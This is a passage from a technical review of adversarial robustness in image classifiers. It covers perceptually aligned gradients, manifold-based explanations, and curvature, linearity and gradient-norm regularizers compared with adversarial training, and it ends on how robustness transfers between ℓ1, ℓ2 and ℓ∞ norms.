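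Another approach is to test how useful the gradients are for other tasks. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer those steps towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images with a robust classifier than with a standard one. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct what its training data looked like. More robust networks generally gave gradients with more recognisable structure. These checks are useful but indirect, and in the first, the diffusion model itself supplies much of the images' realism.

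### The same property without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for the effect in randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + η)], with η drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

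Randomized smoothing guarantees that the prediction is constant within some ℓ2 distance of the input x. Kaur and colleagues trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise but no adversarial examples, then smoothed it with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. They ran PGD towards chosen classes at an ℓ2 radius of 40, which is about a tenth of the pixel range if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. With σ = 1, PGD tended to produce one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it tended to scatter parts of the object across the image.

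Input gradients can therefore match what people see without adversarial training, though Kaur and colleagues judged the match only by eye. They averaged each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, which could account for part of the effect, since a similar technique called SmoothGrad makes even standard networks' gradients look clearer.

Adversarially trained networks don't need the averaging. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at slightly perturbed copies is 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, compared with 0.85 for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The standard CIFAR-10 model's gradient is fairly stable at 0.85 but still looks like noise, so instability alone does not explain why people fail to recognise it.

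### Robustness off the data manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation that extends the two-pixel example to real images. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. A small change to an image then has a part along the manifold, which leads to another plausible image, and a part perpendicular to it.

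Their argument starts from the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class given the image. Its gradient is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

Each term ∇log p(x | j) is called a score (different from a network's class scores) and points towards more typical images of class j. The scores lie along the manifold, so their combination does too. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so any part of the scores that is the same for every class cancels. If the background is unrelated to the label, its contribution cancels, leaving only the object's.

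The gradient is related to robustness because, for small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient in the directions the noise covers. The share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold therefore equals the share of the network's sensitivity to noise that comes from off-manifold directions. The more closely the gradient aligns with the manifold, the less sensitive the network is to noise off the manifold relative to noise along it.

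It remains to explain why robust training should produce this, since it penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues split a penalty on the gradient's squared length into its two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f along the manifold‖² + λ‖∇f off the manifold‖²

The network must have some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so the ordinary loss counteracts the first part of the penalty but not the second. The paper presents this as an informal argument and acknowledges that it gives no rigorous proof for deep networks.

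Another gap is that a Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined off the manifold, where no images occur, so Srinivas and colleagues have to add noise to the data distribution to define it there. It is also a hypothesis that people recognise a gradient exactly when it lies on the object's part of the manifold. And with many diverse classes, the background often predicts the label, so it would not cancel.

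### What happens as robustness increases

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and ℓ2 PGD training, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image to 128 numbers and reconstructed it. They measured how much each ResNet's output changed under random perturbations of a fixed size along the manifold and perpendicular to it.

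With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Stronger training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity but at first barely affected sensitivity along the manifold. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and clean accuracy fell steeply with it.

These curves don't show how much of the gradient lies along the manifold. The estimated manifold has 128 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a network is equally sensitive to random perturbations of the same length along the manifold and off it when only about 4% of the gradient's squared length lies along it. A network can therefore be several times more sensitive along the manifold while most of its gradient still points off it. The estimated manifold also depends on the autoencoder, which may capture coarse shapes better than fine texture. If so, a gradient that is merely smooth would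 appear to lie along the manifold.

To measure how recognisable the gradients are, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the score estimated by a diffusion model. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the estimate is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

The comparison of the two pictures used LPIPS, a similarity measure that uses the internal activations of an image classifier and agrees well with human judgements. As training became more robust, the similarity rose to a peak and then declined. On 64 by 64 ImageNet images, PGD training with too large a radius lowered both the similarity and the accuracy.

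The decline follows from the argument. A network trained to be insensitive to changes along the manifold must also be insensitive to changes in the object itself, so its gradient is unlikely to show the object. Recognisable gradients therefore occur at intermediate levels of robustness and do not keep improving as the training radius grows.

The comparison with a diffusion model has limitations. The diffusion model's score for one class includes the background, which the Bayes-optimal gradient should leave out. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of the classifier's ten class scores and compared the sum with a diffusion model that ignores the class. This tests resemblance to natural images in general, not to a particular class. They found the same pattern with class-specific gradients and a class-specific diffusion model.

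The gradient of a class score can also change without affecting the network's predictions. Adding the same function g(x) to all ten scores changes each score's gradient by ∇g but leaves every probability and decision the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a similar earlier result by Srinivas and Fleuret, that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The paper argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the training attack uses their gradients. This argument is reasonable for the gradient of the loss, but it fails for the gradient of a single score because an attack on the cross-entropy loss also depends only on the probabilities, which g does not change.

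Srinivas and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test directly whether robust networks ignore irrelevant parts of an image. They placed a letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

### Training for aligned gradients

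If aligned gradients were only a by-product of robustness, producing them by other means would not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks only on unperturbed images, with an extra term in the loss:

cross-entropy + λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇zₖ(x), g(x, k))]

Here g(x, k) is a target picture that shows how x should change to look more like class k. The simplest targets are the difference between x and either one fixed image of class k or the average image of that class. The most elaborate target is a diffusion model's score for class k minus its score without a class. By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates ∇log p(k | x).

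They first checked by eye that large changes along the new gradients produced features of the target class, then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
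| Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients aligned with diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Increasing λ made the generated images more recognisable and the networks more robust. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion targets gave 29.3% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, close to the 30.5% from ℓ2 adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 66.0%, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 2.4% with standard training to 25.2%.

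Ganz and colleagues call the robustness comparable to what adversarial training gives, but the claim holds better for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. The robust accuracy of their ℓ∞ baseline is also well below that of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which was more than twice as high as with diffusion targets.

A penalty that acts directly on gradients could produce masked gradients, and Ganz and colleagues rely mainly on AutoAttack to rule this out. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack, so a network whose robustness came entirely from masking would probably not keep 55% accuracy. They also tried blurring, contrast reduction and random noise, but these are crude ways to find adversarial examples and can't settle whether masking occurred. Testing with transferred attacks would strengthen the evidence against masking. Masking probably doesn't explain most of the effect,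 but it could inflate the figures somewhat.

It is less clear that recognisable gradients made the networks robust. The networks gained considerable robustness even when the target was a single arbitrary image of each class, which is a poor guide to how a given photograph should change. Perhaps any target that varies smoothly from pixel to pixel would have helped. Training with a smooth but meaningless target would distinguish between the two explanations.

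Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came close to that control by training a Swin Transformer on ImageNet to align its class-score gradients with the image's edges. They used the same edge map whichever class they selected, so the gradients had to resemble the image but not necessarily show the selected class. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, compared with zero for standard training and 56.1% for three-step PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%, close to the PGD-trained network's 77.2%.

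Training the network to align only the absolute values of its gradient with the edges made the gradient large along the edges, as intended, but did not make the network robust. The gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Displaying only the gradient's size would have made this vulnerable network look perceptually aligned.

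## Whether flatter geometry produces robustness

Adversarial training lowers curvature and raises robust accuracy, but the lower curvature does not necessarily cause the higher accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated how much curvature should affect robustness. They and several later groups also flattened networks using methods other than ordinary adversarial training, then measured how robust those networks were.

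### A bound from slope and curvature

Take a classifier with two classes and an image x that it labels correctly. The loss equals log 2 on the decision boundary, so a perturbation r fools the network if it raises the loss by at least c = log 2 − L(x). Let g be the input gradient, H the Hessian of the loss and ν its largest eigenvalue, with ν not negative. Near the image, the loss is approximately

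L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

For a perturbation of length α, the slope term g·r is at most ‖g‖α and the curvature term is at most ½να². A perturbation that fools the network must therefore satisfy ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c. Solving this quadratic inequality for α gives a lower bound on the boundary distance:

α ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/‖g‖, the distance for a linear loss. The table gives the bound at two slopes for c = 1. This value is only illustrative, since c cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) with cross-entropy.

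| Largest eigenvalue ν | Bound with ‖g‖ = 1 | Bound with ‖g‖ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.090 |

When the loss has a gentle slope, raising its curvature ν from 0 to 24 cuts the distance to the boundary to a quarter, but when the slope is steep, the distance is short even without curvature.

Goodfellow and colleagues were right that a linear function can be fragile, because thousands of small weights can add up to a steep slope. But making a "too linear" network more curved would not fix this, because if c and the slope stay the same, a larger ν can only lower the bound.

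Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived an upper bound by moving along u, the eigenvector for ν. It has the same form as the lower bound, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. They measured an average alignment between g and u of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. For c = ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 4, the distance is between 0.50 and 0.61 when the alignment is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 when it is 0.90.

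### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Both bounds apply to the quadratic approximation, which can differ from the real loss well before the boundary. The earlier classifier with one input, a score of wx and an image at x = 1 shows how large the error can be, because its boundary is at distance 1 for every w. The two bounds coincide in one dimension, so the approximation gives a single distance, which is 1.03 for w = 1, 1.17 for w = 2 and 17.4 for w = 10. The error is so large at w = 10 because the confident classifier's loss is very flat at the image.

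*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network was so confident that almost every entry of its input gradient rounded to zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss achieved little. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the same attack much more effective.

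With ReLU networks, even an exact Hessian H at the image does not capture the kinks in the loss between the image and the boundary. The lower bound would be a guarantee if the loss were smooth and ν were the largest eigenvalue anywhere within the distance considered, but measuring H at one point cannot establish this.

The formula also treats c, ‖g‖ and ν as independent. In practice, training changes them together, so the theory alone cannot show which of them makes a model robust.

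### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore designed CURE, short for curvature regularization, which penalises curvature directly. The ideal penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, but estimating it well takes many gradient computations. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point towards the direction of greatest curvature, CURE uses one direction per image:

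1. It computes the input gradient at the clean image.
2. It takes the sign of each entry and rescales the result to length 1, which gives z.
3. It computes the input gradient again at x + hz.
4. It updates the weights to lower L(x) + ρ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

They applied this for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

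| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues' report, so the networks may differ in more than the training method. On SVHN, CURE had 28.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for standard training.

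Masked gradients explain little of the measured robustness. Increasing the attack to 100 PGD steps lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Croce and Hein later measured 38.5% for the published network, so the original test overstated its robustness by only about three percentage points.

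Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness gained from adversarial training. During CURE training, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose, and the final curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. They suggest that the remaining gap in robustness between the two networks comes from higher-order effects that a second-order penalty does not capture, or from poorly chosen values of ρ and h.

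The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, because CURE resembles adversarial training. It steps in the FGSM direction, z, and the step may be nearly as long as an attack's. The paper says pixel values range from 0 to 255, and on that scale h = 1.5 would change each CIFAR-10 value by only 0.03. If h instead refers to values between 0 and 1, each value changes by about 7/255. The second reading seems more plausible, because the paper aims to measure the gradient over distances that matter to an attack. In that case, CURE would compare the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at something very close to an FGSM example.

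CURE uses the single-step adversarial example differently from FGSM training. FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of the step, which a network can achieve by bending the loss surface so that the loss remains high between the original input and that endpoint. This bending usually changes the gradient, and CURE penalises that change. This may be why CURE produces robustness using a single-step direction, while FGSM training with the same direction often fails.

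### Penalising the local linearity error

Qin and colleagues start from a bound that needs no quadratic approximation. Adding and subtracting the first-order term δ·∇L(x) shows that, for every perturbation δ within the radius,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

If the slope term and the local linearity error γ are both small, no allowed perturbation can raise the loss much. Their local linearity regularizer, LLR, penalises both:

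L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the first-order approximation is least accurate, and λ and μ are weights. For each batch, the algorithm starts δ at a random point, adjusts it over several steps to widen the gap between the loss and its approximation, and then updates the network using the resulting penalty.

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with other methods by training Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks with the same smooth activation, softplus. The table includes a weaker attack with 20 signed-gradient steps and a stronger one, the 200-step multi-targeted attack described earlier. Both attacks use CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

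| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy under the weak attack, and LLR has the highest under the strong one. The size of these differences should be interpreted with some caution, because training details can matter more than the choice among these four methods. The published CURE network had 37.57% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, about eight points less than the retrained one, and Qin and colleagues attribute such improvements largely to the learning-rate schedule.

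A more telling comparison limits the attack used in training to two steps. Adversarial training then failed completely, but training with the linearity penalty alone, without the slope term, gave 44.50% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. It also made γ about as small as adversarial training with 20 steps did. With one step, the linearity penalty failed too, giving 1.60% robust accuracy.

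On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with two-step LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training. LLR training took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. These tests used 1,000 images and an attack that did not target every class. At 16/255, both methods reached only about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

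LLR is good evidence that a nearly linear loss helps, but it does not isolate linearity from slope. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues show that a small γ also limits the slope:

|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √((2/p)(γ + e))

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a local quadratic model. If a perturbation changes the class scores a lot relative to one another, the softmax and the logarithm make the loss bend, even if the scores themselves are linear. The surest way to remove that bending is to make the scores change less. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.01 and negligible e, the slope term can be at most 0.15.

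An explicit slope penalty still helps, since removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

LLR's objective is also close to that of adversarial training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Qin and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 2, γ a weight of 4 and the slope term a weight of 3. By their bound, the total is always at least twice the loss at the perturbed image x + δ*, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on that loss. The search for the perturbed image took 10 steps on this architecture.

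### Penalising only the slope

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues train without perturbed images. They minimise a weighted sum of the clean loss and ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, the most that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise the first-order approximation of the loss. If the loss were exactly linear within that radius, the unweighted sum would be the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. They weight the clean loss by 0.8 and the gradient term by 1.2.

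The table gives results for a Swin Transformer on ImageNet under AutoAttack, beside a network trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

A penalty on clean images alone gave 92% of the robust accuracy at 4/255 in 63% of the training time. The gap grows with the radius, as expected if the gradient at the clean image is less informative farther away.

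The gradient-norm penalty also reduced curvature, although it contains no second derivatives. On clean images, the two robust networks had almost identical averages: a gradient norm of 0.31 for both, Hessian norms of 0.79 and 0.75, and normalised curvatures of 2.15 and 2.17. The standard network had an average gradient norm of 28.7, a Hessian norm of about a million and a normalised curvature of about ten thousand.

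Yet the adversarially trained network was 4.5 points more robust at 4/255 than the network trained with the gradient-norm penalty. Their geometry differed away from the image, where curvature along the attack direction rose faster in the penalized network, followed by the slope and the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network overfits its geometry to clean images. Matching a robust model's slope and curvature at the data points is therefore not enough to match its robustness.

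Earlier gradient penalties had a poor reputation, which seems largely due to the activation function. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the penalty gave 30.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 with GELU, a smooth activation, but 6.8% with ReLU. Adversarial training was much less sensitive to the activation, giving 32.6% with GELU and 31.6% with ReLU. The penalty also left the ReLU network with 16.9% clean accuracy, compared with 60.3% for the GELU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the ReLU network's poor results to its kinks, where the input gradient jumps and the derivative of the penalty can therefore misdirect the weight updates.

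The CIFAR-10 comparison makes the gradient-norm penalty look better than it is because the adversarially trained baseline is weak. A ResNet-18 trained with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the baseline's 42.1%, but the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 50.5%.

### Slope and curvature apart

CURE, LLR and gradient-norm training all lower slope and curvature together. Srinivas and colleagues came closest to separating the two in their CIFAR-100 experiments, for which they devised normalised curvature. Their low-curvature networks use smooth activations with learned sharpness, and a penalty favours lower sharpness. The design also limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The curvature penalty does not use input gradients or attack directions, and it applies everywhere in the input space rather than only near the training images.

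The table gives averages over two ResNet-18s for each method, with robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
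| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting curvature to about a quarter without lowering the slope added only two points of robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1, while the gradient penalty added 23. Once the slope was small, lower curvature helped more, adding 2.3 points at 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. Curvature should matter more at the larger radius because its term in the quadratic approximation grows with the square of the distance.

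CURE produced the same gradient norm as the gradient penalty and almost the same robust accuracy, but higher curvature. Although CURE was designed to penalise curvature, it seems to have worked mainly by reducing the gradient norm, at least in this experiment.

The small effect of curvature alone is hard to reconcile with the quadratic bound. With c = log 2 and each network's average slope and Hessian norm, the bound gives a distance of 0.012 for the standard network and 0.021 for the low-curvature one, an increase of about 70%. The measured gain at 0.1 is equivalent to shifting the robust-accuracy curve outwards by roughly 8%. The calculation is crude because it applies a two-class formula to averages over images from 100 classes. The mismatch also arises because the standard network's activations imitate ReLU with very narrow bends. Its Hessian at a point can therefore be huge, although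 the slope changes much less over a distance of 0.1 than it would if the Hessian stayed that large.

Flattening the loss can therefore reproduce much of adversarial training's robustness, and most of that seems to come from smaller slopes. Low curvature then keeps the slope from growing on the way to the boundary. This division between the effects of slope and curvature is well supported only for small perturbations, because the radii in these experiments are at most two fifths of the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% for every method, which also suggests that the task was much easier than achieving robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255. None of these experiments separates the two effects as cleanly at that radius, and the failure of two-step adversarial training there suggests that nonlinearity matters more.

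### Too little curvature in the activations

A network that was linear everywhere would have no curvature, but it would classify photographs badly. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the best amount of curvature in the activation function. They used three families of smooth activations with an adjustable sharpness α. The simplest is softplus, whose second derivative peaks at α/4. The second is a version of Swish, a/(1 + exp(−αa)), whose second derivative peaks at α/2.

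ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation, had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10. When their peaks were equal and below 15, the three families gave nearly the same robust accuracy. The range of 4 to 10 was also best for a WideResNet-28-10, for two other training methods and for CIFAR-100.

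| Activation | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, usual form | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Adjustable Swish | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Yu and colleagues explain the lower side by a lack of expressive power, since standard networks with very gentle activations also lost clean accuracy. They attribute the upper side to a sharper loss surface. They measured sharpness in networks with standard training, using the diagonal of the Hessian with respect to the weights. This does not directly measure how the loss curves as the image changes, although *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) derives a link between the two kinds of curvature.

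Expressive power also cannot explain the 6.7-point difference in robust accuracy between the usual Swish network and the adjustable one, because the two can compute exactly the same functions. Multiplying the input of a Swish activation with sharpness 1 by α and dividing its output by α gives the same result as using sharpness α, and a ResNet can do both through its weights. The difference must come from which function training finds, given the initial weights, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

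The experiment is still a useful practical guide to activations, although each setting had only one training run. It also gives a reason not to simply maximise smoothness. But it does not show that the loss around an image can be too flat for robustness, because Yu and colleagues did not measure curvature with respect to the image.

### Compared with the best adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, LLR's best network, a Wide-ResNet-40-8, had 52.8% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, and Croce and Hein's tests gave about the same figure. That matched the best results of 2019. Adversarial training has since reached much higher robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an incomplete list of benchmark results, includes a WideResNet-70-16 with 71.1% under AutoAttack.

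Much of that 18-point lead comes from larger networks and more training data, which the published LLR network did not have. Fairer comparisons, with the same architecture and data, give mixed results. LLR beat adversarial training by 2.3 points with the Wide-ResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 and by 7.3 points with the ResNet-152 on ImageNet at 4/255, but the gradient-norm penalty was 4.5 points behind adversarial training with the Swin Transformer.

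How much computation LLR and CURE save depends on which form of adversarial training they are compared with. LLR was five times faster than adversarial training with 30 steps. In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, however, CURE took roughly 500 seconds per epoch, about as long as three-step adversarial training, while standard training took 100 seconds and the gradient penalty 270. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than standard training.

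## How the changes depend on norm, radius, dataset and model size

To isolate the effect of one factor, an experiment would change only that factor, train a standard and a robust network at each setting, and measure all the networks with the same attacks. Published networks rarely allow this. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker data augmentation than the ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. If its boundary were closer to the images, its architecture would be only one of several possible reasons.

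Researchers should also report distances in more than one norm, because adversarial training usually targets only one. The attacks should be similarly strong in each norm. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes). It uses FGSM and two kinds of PGD for ℓ∞, DeepFool and a Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2, and another attack for ℓ1. If the attacks in one norm are weaker than the others, the networks will look more robust in that norm than they are.

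Croce and Hein (2019) introduce FAB, a single attack for all three norms, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the scores as linear and finds the point on the estimated boundary closest to the current point. It also finds the point on that boundary closest to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two points. Once the label changes, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there, so it keeps looking for a shorter perturbation after DeepFool would have stopped. It also accounts for the valid range of pixel values at every step, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect it.

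### Converting between norms

The distance formula for linear classifiers also works for ℓ1, with the largest absolute weight as the divisor instead of ‖w‖₂ or ‖w‖₁. Two sets of weights can both give the image x = (1, 1, 0, 0) a score of 2.

| Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving all the weight to one pixel doubles the ℓ∞ distance, leaves the ℓ2 distance unchanged and halves the ℓ1 distance. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations could therefore make a network more robust in that norm and less robust in another.

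The ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the square root of the participation ratio PR₁ introduced earlier. For CIFAR-10 it can range from 1 to √3072, or about 55. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 if all weights are equal in magnitude, but 0.54 if PR₁ is 300.

For a deep network, robustness in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm guarantees very little robustness in the other. If no perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 changes the label of an input with 3072 values, then no perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, changes it either. Robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 length of 8/255, or 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

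The guarantee from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is weak because it has to cover a perturbation concentrated in a single pixel value. Most perturbations are more spread out. A random one of ℓ2 length 0.5 typically changes its most affected pixel value by about 8.5/255 and most others by far less, so it almost fits within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A full-size FGSM perturbation at that ℓ∞ limit, however, is more than three times as long as the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. ℓ∞ training should therefore help more against ℓ2 attacks than ℓ2 training helps against ℓ∞ attacks, at least at these two radii.

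### How much protection carries over

As expected, protection carried over between norms, but unequally, in the ResNet-18s that Ganz and colleagues trained as baselines. Under AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5, the ℓ∞-trained network was only about four points less robust than the ℓ2-trained one. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the ℓ2-trained network had roughly half the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained one, though the ℓ∞-trained network was itself weak for its architecture.

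Mickisch and colleagues also trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and measured larger ℓ2 distances on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They contrast this with earlier studies in which ℓ∞ training transferred poorly to other norms. Both findings can be right, because a distance can double and still be shorter than the radius another study tests. Mickisch and colleagues had not published results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

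MNIST may also be a special case. Nearly all of its pixels are black or white, so a network can resist ℓ∞ perturbations by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.5 then has no effect on a fully black or white pixel, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length just over 0.5 can flip one. Mądry and colleagues found thresholding filters in the first layer of their robust MNIST network. Photographs have many intermediate values, which rounding would destroy.

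Training can also target several norms at once, though this may reduce clean accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates two published CIFAR-10 networks, both PreAct ResNet-18s. The one trained for ℓ1 robustness classifies 8,706 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, and the one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations classifies 8,174 correctly. Different groups trained these networks, so training against more norms may not account for all of the 5.3-point difference.

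Adversarial training at the usual ℓ2 limit also lowers clean accuracy less than training at the usual ℓ∞ limit. Bunzel finds that CIFAR-10 networks lose an average of 3.5 points of clean accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, compared with 7.6 points at ℓ∞ 8/255, and attributes the difference to the weaker ℓ2 limit. Ganz and colleagues' two baselines differ in clean accuracy by a similar amount.

### Larger training radii

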